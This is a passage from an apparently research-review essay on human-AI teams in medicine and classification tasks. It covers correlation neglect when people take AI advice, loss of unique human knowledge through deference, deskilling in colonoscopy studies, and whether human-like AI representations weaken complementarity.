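| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At an overlap of 0.7, for instance, advice from an AI with a precision of 1 raises the doctor's loss from 0.200 to 0.206. Advice from an AI with a precision of 3 lowers it to 0.191, which is better than either the doctor or the AI does alone. At a precision of 5, the advice lowers the doctor's loss to 0.170, but the AI alone does slightly better, with a loss of 0.167.

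Saurabh Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms people advised by AI if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. For example, at an overlap of 0.5, the doctor already has half of the AI's evidence. When the AI's precision is 4, that shared evidence is half of what the doctor knows. When its precision reaches 8, the shared evidence is everything the doctor knows. The doctor then has nothing to add and should adopt the AI's estimate, for a loss of 0.111. Instead, the doctor counts the shared evidence twice, and the loss is 0.124.

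That is far better than 0.200, the doctor's loss without advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, teams beat the person but fall short of the AI, and the model shows that correlation neglect could produce this pattern. If people used the advice optimally, they would never do worse than the AI, so teaching them to recognise familiar evidence would delay automation. Designing AI systems to supply what people miss would also delay it.

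### Do experts really double-count?

The best evidence comes from the radiology experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, which first appeared as a working paper in July 2023. Its AI dates from 2019, so it doesn't show what current systems can do, but the experiment is about how people use advice. The AI's probabilities did not help the radiologists on average, even though the radiologists did not ignore them. When the probabilities were on the screen, the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%.

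The AI's predictions could have made the radiologists more accurate, but the radiologists did not achieve that gain. Accuracy here means how well a reader ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.85, and a formula combining its probabilities with the radiologists' scored 0.88.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those already confident that no disease was present.

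To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A second group of 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers then fitted several models of how the radiologists might have combined their own judgment with the AI's.

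The best-fitting account involves two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.26, where 1 is correct, compared with 0.88 for their own), and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who makes only that mistake still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, and adjusting it too little is better than not adjusting it at all.

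A person who treats an AI's estimate as independent of their own can revise their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks the disease is 60% likely, while an AI given the same X-ray puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their estimate. But the radiologist has already taken the X-ray into account, and all the AI adds is a lower reading of it, so the radiologist's estimate should come down.

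The researchers estimate that treating the AI as independent pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, advice moved radiologists 0.042 further, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the combined opinion of a specialist panel, which served as the right answer. In another 25.1%, it pointed the right way without going too far, and advice moved radiologists 0.095 closer. In the rest, it pointed the right way but could overshoot, and advice moved them 0.032 further away. These effects nearly cancel, which explains why advice made little difference on average.

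Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. This rules out the rival explanation that, for fear of liability, they let an AI raise their suspicions but never lower them. The case for correlation neglect is still indirect, because the researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image and had to infer it from the probabilities reported without the AI. They also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

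The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. They were told this in the instructions, and they had to pass a comprehension test and look at 50 examples before starting. Knowing which evidence an AI has seen is therefore not enough to prevent double-counting. A person also has to work out, for each case, how much of the AI's answer that evidence explains, and a probability alone gives little help with that.

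Consistent with the model, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists' actual behavior makes it best to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to assign many more cases to the two together.

### Trust changes the thresholds

The first model assumes that a doctor gives the AI full weight, so it doesn't describe one who underweights it. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), including those who built the first model, adapt it to yes-or-no decisions and add two quantities. Awareness is how much of the overlap the person allows for, from none to all. Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 is correct for someone who also allows for the overlap.

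Low trust partly protects a person who is unaware of the overlap. Advice from a weak AI does harm only if the overlap is above 1 − trust/2, which is 0.5 at full trust and 0.86 at a trust of 0.285. The limit is higher at low trust because a person who discounts the AI's advice also discounts the double-counted evidence in it. But low trust is a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At a trust of 0.285, an AI with about 2.3 times as much information as the person does better alone than the team does, even when the two share no evidence. This would never happen with full trust and no overlap.

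Kong and colleagues estimated the trust value of 0.285 from ChatBench, a collection of conversations in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older language models. They used 2,199 answers from 315 workers. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with an AI. With GPT-4o they reached 85%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o by itself. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b they reached 79.5%, about the same as the model by itself (78.7%). The estimated trust is very close to the weight that the radiologists gave their AI, although the tasks and the people had little in common.

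The evidence for correlation neglect was less clear. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but one method estimated their awareness of it at about a third of the maximum and another at the maximum. The overlap on these questions was probably too small for the difference to matter much. The results from radiologists therefore remain the main evidence that people double-count an AI's advice, and underweighting it seems to be the more general habit.

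Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that used the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question to choose between their answers. With GPT-4o, the rule beat the actual workers by 2.6 percentage points, mostly by accepting the AI's answer more often. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's reasoning and reject an answer that made no sense. In the mathematical model, however, advice is a single number that conveys all of the AI's information, so there is no reasoning to inspect.

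### What the overlap model leaves out

The claim that automation eventually wins depends on overlap staying the same as AI improves. Saurabh Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that an AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool. If a doctor knows 300 of the 1,000 cues in the pool, an AI that uses 100 cues will share about 30 with the doctor, and one that uses 500 will share about 150, so the overlap is about 0.3 in both cases. Amin and colleagues accept that the overlap would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data, or if people started paying attention to different things.

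Real systems don't sample at random. On the ChatBench questions, Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of 0.13 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-4o, which is consistent with weaker models relying more on knowledge that people also have. The overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. These estimates are shaky, however, because a second method gave much higher overlaps, 0.37 for Llama and 0.48 for GPT-4o, and reversed their order. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure overlap, which the whole theoretical model depends on.

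Even a fixed overlap doesn't make automation inevitable, because the AI may use up its pool of evidence before it can outperform the person it advises. Suppose half of a doctor's precision of 4 comes from examining the patient, which the AI can't do, and the other half from records in a pool with a total precision of 8. The overlap is then 2/8, or 0.25, and the AI alone would need a precision above 10.7 to beat the advised doctor, but it can't exceed 8. Using every record, the AI has a loss of 0.111, compared with 0.101 for the doctor who takes its advice and double-counts the shared records. People may therefore stay useful for as long as they have evidence that an AI can't reach, even if they never learn to use its advice properly.

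The model also leaves out concepts. In it, anyone with the same cues reaches the same estimate, and people and AI err only because their evidence is limited and noisy. Yet the radiologists and the software in Watanabe's study had the same scans and missed different lesions. One could stretch the word "cue" to cover whatever a reader gets out of a scan, so that two readers of one scan could have little overlap. Kong and colleagues do something like this when they count a standard textbook derivation as shared evidence. But a cue in the model is always sound evidence that its owner weighs correctly, and the snow behind a husky isn't sound evidence of what the animal is. An AI that learned to look at the animal instead of the snow would represent the task more as people do, and its overlap with them might rise. It would also make fewer mistakes, and the model doesn't show which effect would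 matter more to the team.

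## Do people lose their distinctive knowledge when they work with an AI?

The overlap model treats what a person and an AI have in common as fixed, though someone who sees an AI's answers all day may start to give the same ones. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects "unique human knowledge", which they define as what humans know that an AI does not. On a task with right answers, this knowledge shows up in the cases a person gets right and the AI gets wrong.

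Fügener and colleagues found that people who take advice from the same AI converge on similar answers. Each person becomes more accurate but loses some of their unique knowledge, and groups of advised people do worse than groups without an AI.

### How better individuals can make a worse group

Suppose ten people answer ten yes-or-no questions. Each person gets three wrong, and exactly three people miss each question. Everyone is 70% accurate, but a majority vote is right every time, by seven to three. Now they all consult an AI that gets two questions wrong, and they adopt all its answers. Each person's accuracy rises to 80%, but the majority vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, because all ten people now miss the same two questions, even though seven people had known the answer to each one before consulting the AI.

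Real people accept only some advice. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, work out when it makes an individual more accurate. Let p be the chance that the person is right alone and q the chance that the AI is right. Let a be how often a mistaken person accepts correct advice, and b how often a person who is right accepts wrong advice. Advice helps if

q × a × (1 − p) > (1 − q) × b × p.

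The left side is the share of cases in which the AI corrects the person. The right side is the share in which the person gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and each of these cases is a loss of unique human knowledge. In this model, advice never adds to that knowledge, so anyone who sometimes gives up a correct answer this way loses some of it, even if their overall accuracy improves.

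Suppose a person is right 68% of the time, an AI is right 77% of the time, and their errors are independent. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where only the AI was right and in 20% of the cases where only the person was right. At those rates, the person gains 8.4 percentage points of accuracy and loses 3.1, which is a net benefit for someone working alone. But the share of cases that only the person gets right falls from 15.6% to 12.5%.

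### What happened with 100 images

The data come from an experiment in August 2019, in which 458 online workers in the United States each classified the same 100 images. For each image, they chose from ten similar classes, such as breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures of each class. One group of 146 worked alone, 160 saw the class that an image-recognition network recommended, and 152 saw both the recommendation and the network's level of certainty. The network classified 77 of the images correctly.

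Fügener, Walzner and Gupta later used these data to simulate groups of up to ten people. They fitted straight lines relating a group's accuracy to the AI's certainty about an image. The table gives each line's value at two levels of certainty.

| People in the group | AI 77% certain: no advice | AI 77% certain: advice | AI 40% certain: no advice | AI 40% certain: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 81% | 56% | 54% |
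| 3 | 76% | 84% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 77% | 53% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 81% | 53% |

At 77% certainty, AI advice improves one person's accuracy by 13 points. But adding nine more people raises accuracy by only three points when starting with an advised person, compared with 19 points when starting with an unadvised person. Groups of about seven or more do better without the AI.

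The loss is much greater on images where the AI's confidence is low. When its confidence is 40%, advice lowers one person's accuracy by only two points but lowers the accuracy of a group of ten by 28 points. Without advice, the group can still get most of these images right, because its members make different mistakes. Adding people to the advised group doesn't help. But when the AI's confidence is close to 100%, even groups of ten do better with advice.

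With AI advice, people's confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, analysed how certain the same workers said they were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Without advice, people were 0.56 points more certain of their right answers than of their wrong ones. With advice, they became more certain of both, but particularly of the wrong ones, and the difference fell to 0.40. That makes confidence less useful for combining human and AI answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, treat calibrated confidence in both the human and the AI as one route to complementarity.

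### Forecasts and ideas

The same thing can happen with numerical estimates. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* considers experts who each adjust an AI's forecast using their own knowledge, and a manager who then averages the results. Suppose that the AI and every expert have independent errors with a variance of 1, and that each expert goes halfway to the AI's forecast. One expert's error variance then falls from 1 to 0.5. But for n experts, the variance of the average is

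1/4 + 1/(4n),

compared with 1/n if they had never seen the AI. At three experts the two are equal. At ten, the advised group has a variance of 0.275 and the unadvised group 0.1, because averaging cancels the experts' separate errors but leaves the AI's in place.

In this example, though, the experts' knowledge is not lost, because a manager who knows the AI's forecast and the weight everyone gave it can subtract the AI's contribution and recover the original estimates. That is impossible when people replace their answer with the AI's, as the workers did when they accepted a recommended class. And a manager who doesn't know how much the experts relied on the AI may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, which is correlation neglect applied to a whole group's estimates.

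There is also evidence of convergence in open-ended work. Berger and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which language models helped individuals produce ideas faster, but different people's ideas became less diverse. This may not matter to a firm that needs one good slogan, but it is a problem for a research field that relies on people pursuing different hunches.

### Do people also lose skill?

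A 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that people's own knowledge may not return when the AI is switched off, as it should if they had only been copying the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

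The doctors were still using the technology in other examinations, although Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* presents the fall as what happens when the technology suddenly disappears. The study had no control group, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

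A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
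|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result counts against a lasting loss of that size, although a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because they had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and because some did few examinations at the end.

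Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss is temporary. A doctor who switches between examinations with and without the software may search less carefully in all of them, then recover once the software is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the software, may never have relied on it much.

Neither study measured knowledge that only the humans had. If a doctor loses the ability to find polyps that the software also finds, the doctor does worse alone, but the two together may find just as many. They find fewer if the doctor stops noticing polyps that the software misses. Researchers would have to run the software on recordings of the unassisted examinations to learn which kind of polyp the doctors had begun to miss.

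### Is this what premise 3 predicts?

Premise 3 holds that sharing representations removes the differences between a team's members. Advice did reduce the differences in the image experiment, but deference is enough to explain this, because the workers had little opportunity to learn how the AI represented the images. They saw a class name and perhaps a level of certainty, but not which features had led to the recommendation, and they found out how well they had done only at the end. A worker could accept "Swiss mountain dog" and still see the dog exactly as before.

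A better test would be to take the AI away and give people new images. People who had adopted its representation should make its characteristic mistakes without having seen its answers, while the errors of people who had only deferred to it should become as varied as before. The Norwegian results fit deference somewhat better, since detection rates showed no lasting change, but a detection rate doesn't show which polyps a doctor found.

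Some effects of an AI lie between copying and learning. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when detection software was running. Those doctors may have kept all their own categories but collected less evidence to apply them to. In a 2025 survey described in Communications of the ACM, knowledge workers reported leaving problem-solving to generative AI and concentrating on gathering and integrating its responses. Over years, people who work like this might well come to divide up problems as the AI does, especially if it explains itself. These studies don't show whether that happens.

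So the evidence here gives premise 3 little support. It does show that team members can lose their differences just because one sees the other's answer first, even if they share no representation of the task. Building an AI that represents the world completely differently from people would not prevent this.

### Keeping human judgement independent

If deference causes the loss, changing who sees which advice, and when, should prevent much of it. Fügener and colleagues tried personalising the advice, and Taudien and colleagues report that this worked for groups of every size tested. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) also took group size into account. Its model implies that larger groups should get less advice, because in larger groups wrong advice does more harm relative to the good that correct advice does. In the ten-question example, correct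 advice on eight questions gained the group nothing, since the majority already had them right, but wrong advice on the other two made it get both wrong. In the paper's experiment, withholding advice according to group size made the groups more accurate.

This is difficult because the system has to predict when its advice will help before anyone knows the right answer. It also has to withhold advice that would make some individuals more accurate, and a doctor personally responsible for a patient might reasonably object to that.

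Showing the AI's certainty is simpler, and it seems to help groups more than Taudien and colleagues suggest. They report that it did not have the desired effect, because people accepted less of the AI's advice even when it was correct. At 77% certainty, the lines that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta fitted to these workers give an accuracy of 80% for one person and 87% for a group of ten. The group does as well as ten people without advice and three points better than ten who saw only the recommendation. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also rose to 0.67. On images where the AI was 40% certain, however, the group of ten reached only 62%, far below the 81% of an unadvised group.

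Fügener, Walzner and Gupta got a larger gain by dividing up the images. In their simulation, with enough labour for one person per image, the AI alone classified the 64 images it was most certain about. One person with advice classified each of the next 16, and several people without advice worked on each of the 20 hardest. Overall, this kind of division improved accuracy by 19.5 percentage points compared with one unadvised person per image. Giving everyone advice on every image improved it by 11.7 points, and using only the AI improved it by 8.9. But nobody checks the 64 images, so any confident errors the AI makes on them go uncorrected.

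People can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the deepfake and criminal rearrest datasets that Berger and colleagues used, participants did this and could then revise their answers. Asking a second, independent person to settle disagreements still gave more accurate results, so recording a judgement first doesn't ensure that people use the advice well. It does preserve an answer that the AI hasn't influenced, which others can pool or compare with the AI's later. However, people have to work through every case themselves, including the easy ones. Kokje et al. (2026), who studied face matching, conclude that no single choice of when to show the advice suits every use.

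Another option is to show people advice from several AIs, so that they see disagreement instead of a single recommendation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who consulted three AIs became more accurate on all three tasks when the AIs disagreed. With five AIs, a nearly even split left people uncertain and made their decisions worse.

Independence is worthwhile only if people know something that the AI doesn't. Berger and colleagues also compared their independent procedure with advice that came with an explanation, and the procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people did with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. The second person's accuracy mattered for the same reason. The procedure beat ordinary advice by 5.6 to 17 percentage points when that person was among the most accurate third, depending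 on how good the first person was, but did slightly worse than advice when the second person was among the least accurate third.

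## Does making an AI represent a task as people do weaken the team?

People who copy an AI's answers can lose their distinctive knowledge without learning to represent anything differently. Training an AI to represent a task more as people do tests the supposed conflict more directly. If a person and an AI err differently because they represent the task differently (premise 2), and sharing representations removes the difference (premise 3), then each step towards human-like representations should reduce the team's advantage.

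### Different answers and different representations

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement that people usually treat as one. Divergence is a difference between judgements, as when one person gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Misalignment is a difference between the representations behind the judgements, and either can occur without the other.

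Their example of misalignment without divergence is Galileo, whom the Roman Inquisition convicted of heresy in 1633 for saying that the Sun was at the centre of the universe. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models described very different structures but predicted almost the same positions of the planets in the sky. Anyone who asked Galileo and Pope Urban VIII for the date of the next eclipse would have thought they agreed. Different representations therefore don't guarantee different answers, let alone different errors, which weakens premise 2.

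In the reverse case, people share a concept but give different answers. Two people may both believe that vaccines come out of scientific research, but disagree about whether vaccination should be mandatory because only one of them trusts that research. This counts against premise 3. One could object that trust in science is also part of how a person represents vaccines. Oktar and colleagues accept this, agreeing that if two people shared everything relevant to a judgement and reasoned alike, their answers would have to match. So premise 3 is true when sharing is complete, but people and AI only ever share some parts of a representation, and the effect depends on which parts.

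Researchers usually measure representational alignment by comparing similarity judgements. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths show the same objects to a person and an AI, find out how similar each considers every pair, and correlate the two sets of answers. The method doesn't measure how either one encodes a single object. Two people might experience red differently, but if both place it closer to purple than to green, their judgements will match. The result depends on which objects the researchers choose, and a high correlation doesn't mean that the person or the AI is right about them.

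### Do similar representations go with similar errors?

If premise 2 is right, systems with similar representations should tend to make similar mistakes. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, checked this on several collections of images and videos. One of their measures, error consistency, compares how often two judges are right or wrong together with how often this would happen by chance:

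error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of cases. If this happens on 80% of cases instead, their error consistency is 0.375, and they are both wrong on 10% of cases rather than 4%. An oracle that always picked the better of their two answers would then be right 90% of the time rather than 96%.

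Xu and colleagues add a measure of whether two judges choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two students who keep picking the same wrong options in a multiple-choice exam have probably misunderstood the same thing. This measure correlated strongly with the similarity of the systems' internal representations. Errors were also more similar between people, and between networks, than between people and networks.

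All of this fits premise 2 but doesn't show that the representations cause the errors. The datasets recorded people's answers but not their internal states, so the link between errors and representations comes from comparing networks with one another. Networks with similar representations may also have similar designs or training data, which could produce similar errors independently of the representations.

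Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a reason to trust a system, and suggest adding their measures to the training objective so that future models' errors are more like people's. Steyvers and colleagues advise the opposite, that an AI's judgement should be as independent of people's as possible. A radiologist might find it easier to understand software that misses the same lesions she does, but it wouldn't help her find them.

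### What human-like training does to a vision model

Testing premise 3 requires an experiment that changes an AI's representation. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports one. Vision models capture fairly well which dog breeds look alike, but they are much worse at capturing broad categories. One standard model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

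The researchers started with existing data from people who had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. They adjusted a large model until its choices resembled people's. They used this "teacher" model to generate similarity judgements for many more sets of three photographs, then trained other vision models to match those judgements. In these models' representations, lizards moved closer to other animals and away from fruit.

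To check the result, the researchers collected new human judgements. On sets drawn from broadly different categories, the models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time before the training, where guessing would give 33%. After the training they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more than the 62% agreement the researchers report among people.

The models also got better at other tasks. They improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single labelled picture. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier.

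Whether a team would benefit depends on which errors the training removes and which it adds. The following invented figures are for 100 cases judged by a person who is always right on 70 of them.

| | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Both right | Both wrong | AI alone | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 15 | 20 | 55 | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| AI learns some of what the person knew | 5 | 20 | 65 | 10 | 85 | 90 |
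| AI also picks up some of the person's mistakes | 5 | 10 | 65 | 20 | 75 | 80 |

In the second row, the person's unique knowledge has shrunk from 15 cases to five, but the best possible result is still 90, and the team now depends less on someone choosing the right answer when the person and the AI disagree. In the third row, the AI is as accurate as it was at the start, but the best possible result has fallen to 80. Premise 3 predicts this loss, which is why a fair test has to hold accuracy steady.

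The gains on ImageNet-A look more like the second row, because people already do comparatively well on those photographs. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not pair their models with people or check whether the models had begun to make typically human mistakes, so the third row remains possible. One possible sign of it is that, on odd-one-out questions about the broad categories, training raised the correlations between the models' uncertainty and people's response times from at most 0.18 to around 0.5. An AI that is unsure wherever people hesitate would be less help to them on those questions. But odd-one-out questions have no objectively right answer, so this isn't yet evidence of shared errors.

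The training made the representations of AI models that had learned in different ways much more similar to one another. A hospital that bought three such systems to get three independent opinions might therefore get less independent ones, although the researchers compared the models' representations and not their mistakes.

A partial move towards human representations may not even improve the AI. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between similarity to human representations and learning from a single example, with very similar and very dissimilar models learning better than those in between.

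### Sharing a representation to pass on knowledge

The table assumes an oracle, but knowledge that only the AI has helps a person little if they can't understand it. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) measured how much a learner gains from sharing a teacher's representation. In their task, a teacher and a student have the same items laid out on a grid, where neighbouring items count as similar. The teacher knows every item's label and reveals one labelled example from each category, and the student has to label the rest.

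The researchers varied the teacher's knowledge and its representation separately. They made a teacher less expert by giving it wrong labels, and misaligned by rearranging its grid so that it no longer matched the student's. A misaligned teacher can give an example that is correct but misleading. It might choose an item that is in the middle of a category on its own grid but among members of another category on the student's. A student who labels items by their resemblance to the example will then mislabel the item's neighbours.

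The researchers ran simulations and then an experiment in which machines taught 480 people. Some participants worked with plain grid positions and others with stick-figure dinosaurs whose features changed gradually across the grid. Better alignment generally led to better learning, and it could make up for many errors by the teacher. Students did about as well with a teacher that had an alignment of 0.8 and a 40% error rate as with one that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3, though the researchers calculated the effect of errors afterwards. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, apparently because people didn't expect categories to be arranged that way.

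This is a problem for premise 3. The well-aligned teachers had the same arrangement of items as their students but still knew labels that the students didn't. Sharing the representation preserved this difference in knowledge and let the students use it.

The benefit may be smaller in ordinary work with an AI. The students got a single set of examples and couldn't ask questions or find out how reliable the teacher was, whereas a radiologist can spend months learning how a program's categories differ from the usual ones. The students also had to generalise from the examples to new items. A radiologist who only wants to know whether the software has marked a spot on a scan can use the answer without sharing the software's measure of similarity.

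It is also unclear whose representation an AI should share. In simulations, a teacher that chose its examples to suit one student got good results, but the average result fell quickly as the researchers added students with different grids. Any widely used AI has this problem. Even the two radiologists whom Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested sometimes disagreed about which X-rays were alike.

Oktar and colleagues propose a compromise for teams whose members work on different parts of a problem. The members would be free to develop different representations, but would regularly exchange a few informative examples, such as typical instances of a category, so that they can still understand one another. This would keep some of the diversity that helps solve problems. They offer this as a direction for research and don't say how many examples would be enough.

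### Agreement, trust and correction

There is also a formal argument that a single AI can't both align with people and complement them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Hasan Amin, Yin and Khanna, February 2026) derives it from a model of when people accept advice.

In the model, a person who is confident about a case ignores the AI. A person who is unsure accepts the AI's answer with a probability that depends on trust, and trust depends on how often the AI has agreed with the person's confident answers:

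probability of accepting advice = 1 − c,

where c is the share of confident cases on which the AI contradicts the person. If h is the person's error rate on the unsure cases and a is the AI's, then on those cases

team's error rate = a + (h − a) × c.

Suppose a person is wrong on half of the cases they are unsure about, and ignores an AI's advice on those cases at the same rate that the AI contradicts them on cases they are confident about. One AI is wrong on 20% of the unsure cases and contradicts the person on 10% of the confident ones, so the team is wrong on 23% of the unsure cases. A second AI is wrong on only 10% of the unsure cases but contradicts the person on 60% of the confident ones. Its advice is better, but the person mostly ignores it, so the team is wrong on 34% of the unsure cases.

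A designer therefore aims to make the AI accurate where people are unsure and to make it agree with them where they are confident. Hasan Amin and colleagues call the first aim complementarity and the second alignment. The formula also implies that losing trust does more harm when the AI's advice is better, because c is multiplied by the difference between the person's error rate and the AI's.

The two objectives can conflict when one model has to meet both. In the paper's simulation of college admissions, a committee looks at each applicant's test score and school grades, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee is confident about privileged applicants, for whom the right decision depends 75% on the score and 25% on the grades. It is unsure about underprivileged applicants, for whom the weights are reversed. An applicant with a score of 0.8 and grades of 0.3 gets 0.675 under the first weighting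 and 0.425 under the second. The pass mark is 0.5, so this applicant should be admitted if privileged and rejected if underprivileged. A formula that ignores the applicant's group has to get one of these two cases wrong.

The paper's trade-off theorem puts a lower limit on the cost. Take any model and adjust its settings slightly, in whichever direction increases agreement fastest. The price of the adjustment is the loss it adds on unsure cases divided by the loss it removes on confident ones, where loss on confident cases means disagreement with the person. Then

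price ≥ (λ/κ) × (s/t) × (−cos φ).

Here s is the distance between the model's current settings and the best settings for unsure cases, and t is the distance to the best settings for agreement. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest, so −cos φ is positive when an adjustment that reduces one loss increases the other. λ measures the relative curvature of the two losses. κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy on confident cases.

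As a model approaches the best settings for agreement, t shrinks towards zero. Provided that the two directions stay opposed, the harm to advice on unsure cases per unit of agreement gained then grows without limit, because further adjustments add hardly any agreement but still make the advice worse. The lower limit on this harm is also higher when people's confidence is more often misplaced. If they are right on 90% of their confident cases, κ is 0.8. If they are right on 60%, κ is 0.2 and the limit is four times as high.

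Under the theorem, an adjustment can serve both objectives when φ is less than 90 degrees, because the right-hand side is then negative. The derivation of κ assumes that there are two possible answers and that human and AI errors are independent once the right answer is known. Hasan Amin and colleagues think independence is plausible for cases that people find easy, but human and AI errors were positively correlated in the medical and forecasting studies.

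They propose training two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers when they are confident, and the other learns to answer correctly when they aren't. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. It needs no information about how confident the person is at that moment, and the paper proves that under certain conditions, including well-calibrated models, it does almost as well as a system that has this information. The gain over a single model should be largest when confident and unsure cases are about equally common, people are reliable when confident, and the two models differ a lot.

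### What the two-model test measured

Hasan Amin and colleagues tested the remedy on images of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people confuse. The researchers simulated people from 4,644 human labels of 500 images and had them accept advice according to the model. They stopped training each network at roughly human accuracy so that the simulated people could still contribute. Without advice, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

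| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained only for agreement | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained only for unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model team did 9% better (6.0 percentage points) than the team with the standard model and 6% better (4.2 percentage points) than the team with the single model trained for teamwork.

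But the two models without the person scored higher, at 82.6%. The most accurate team in the table therefore doesn't achieve complementarity in the strict sense, because it scored 7.5 points lower than its own AI. The teams in the third and fourth rows do achieve it, though their scores are lower.

The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that one model is not enough. The two-model system chooses its answer using only the image, so a single larger or longer-trained network could in principle give the same answers. In the admissions example, the conflict disappears if the formula can use different weights for the two groups. The limit therefore applies to models that are too simple, or too briefly trained, to treat the two kinds of case differently.

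"Alignment" here means agreeing with people's confident answers. The aligned model reduces what Oktar and colleagues call divergence, but it may do so with a representation that no person would recognise. For example, it could use the grass to identify every dog that people identify. An AI that shared people's concepts could still contradict them often. The trade-off theorem is therefore about agreeing with people and correcting them, and it does not affect premise 3.

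The trust model is an assumption too. Hasan Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted an AI less after it contradicted them on cases they felt sure about. They simplify this by assuming that trust falls in exact proportion to these contradictions. Their simulations can't confirm that rule because the simulated people are built to follow it.

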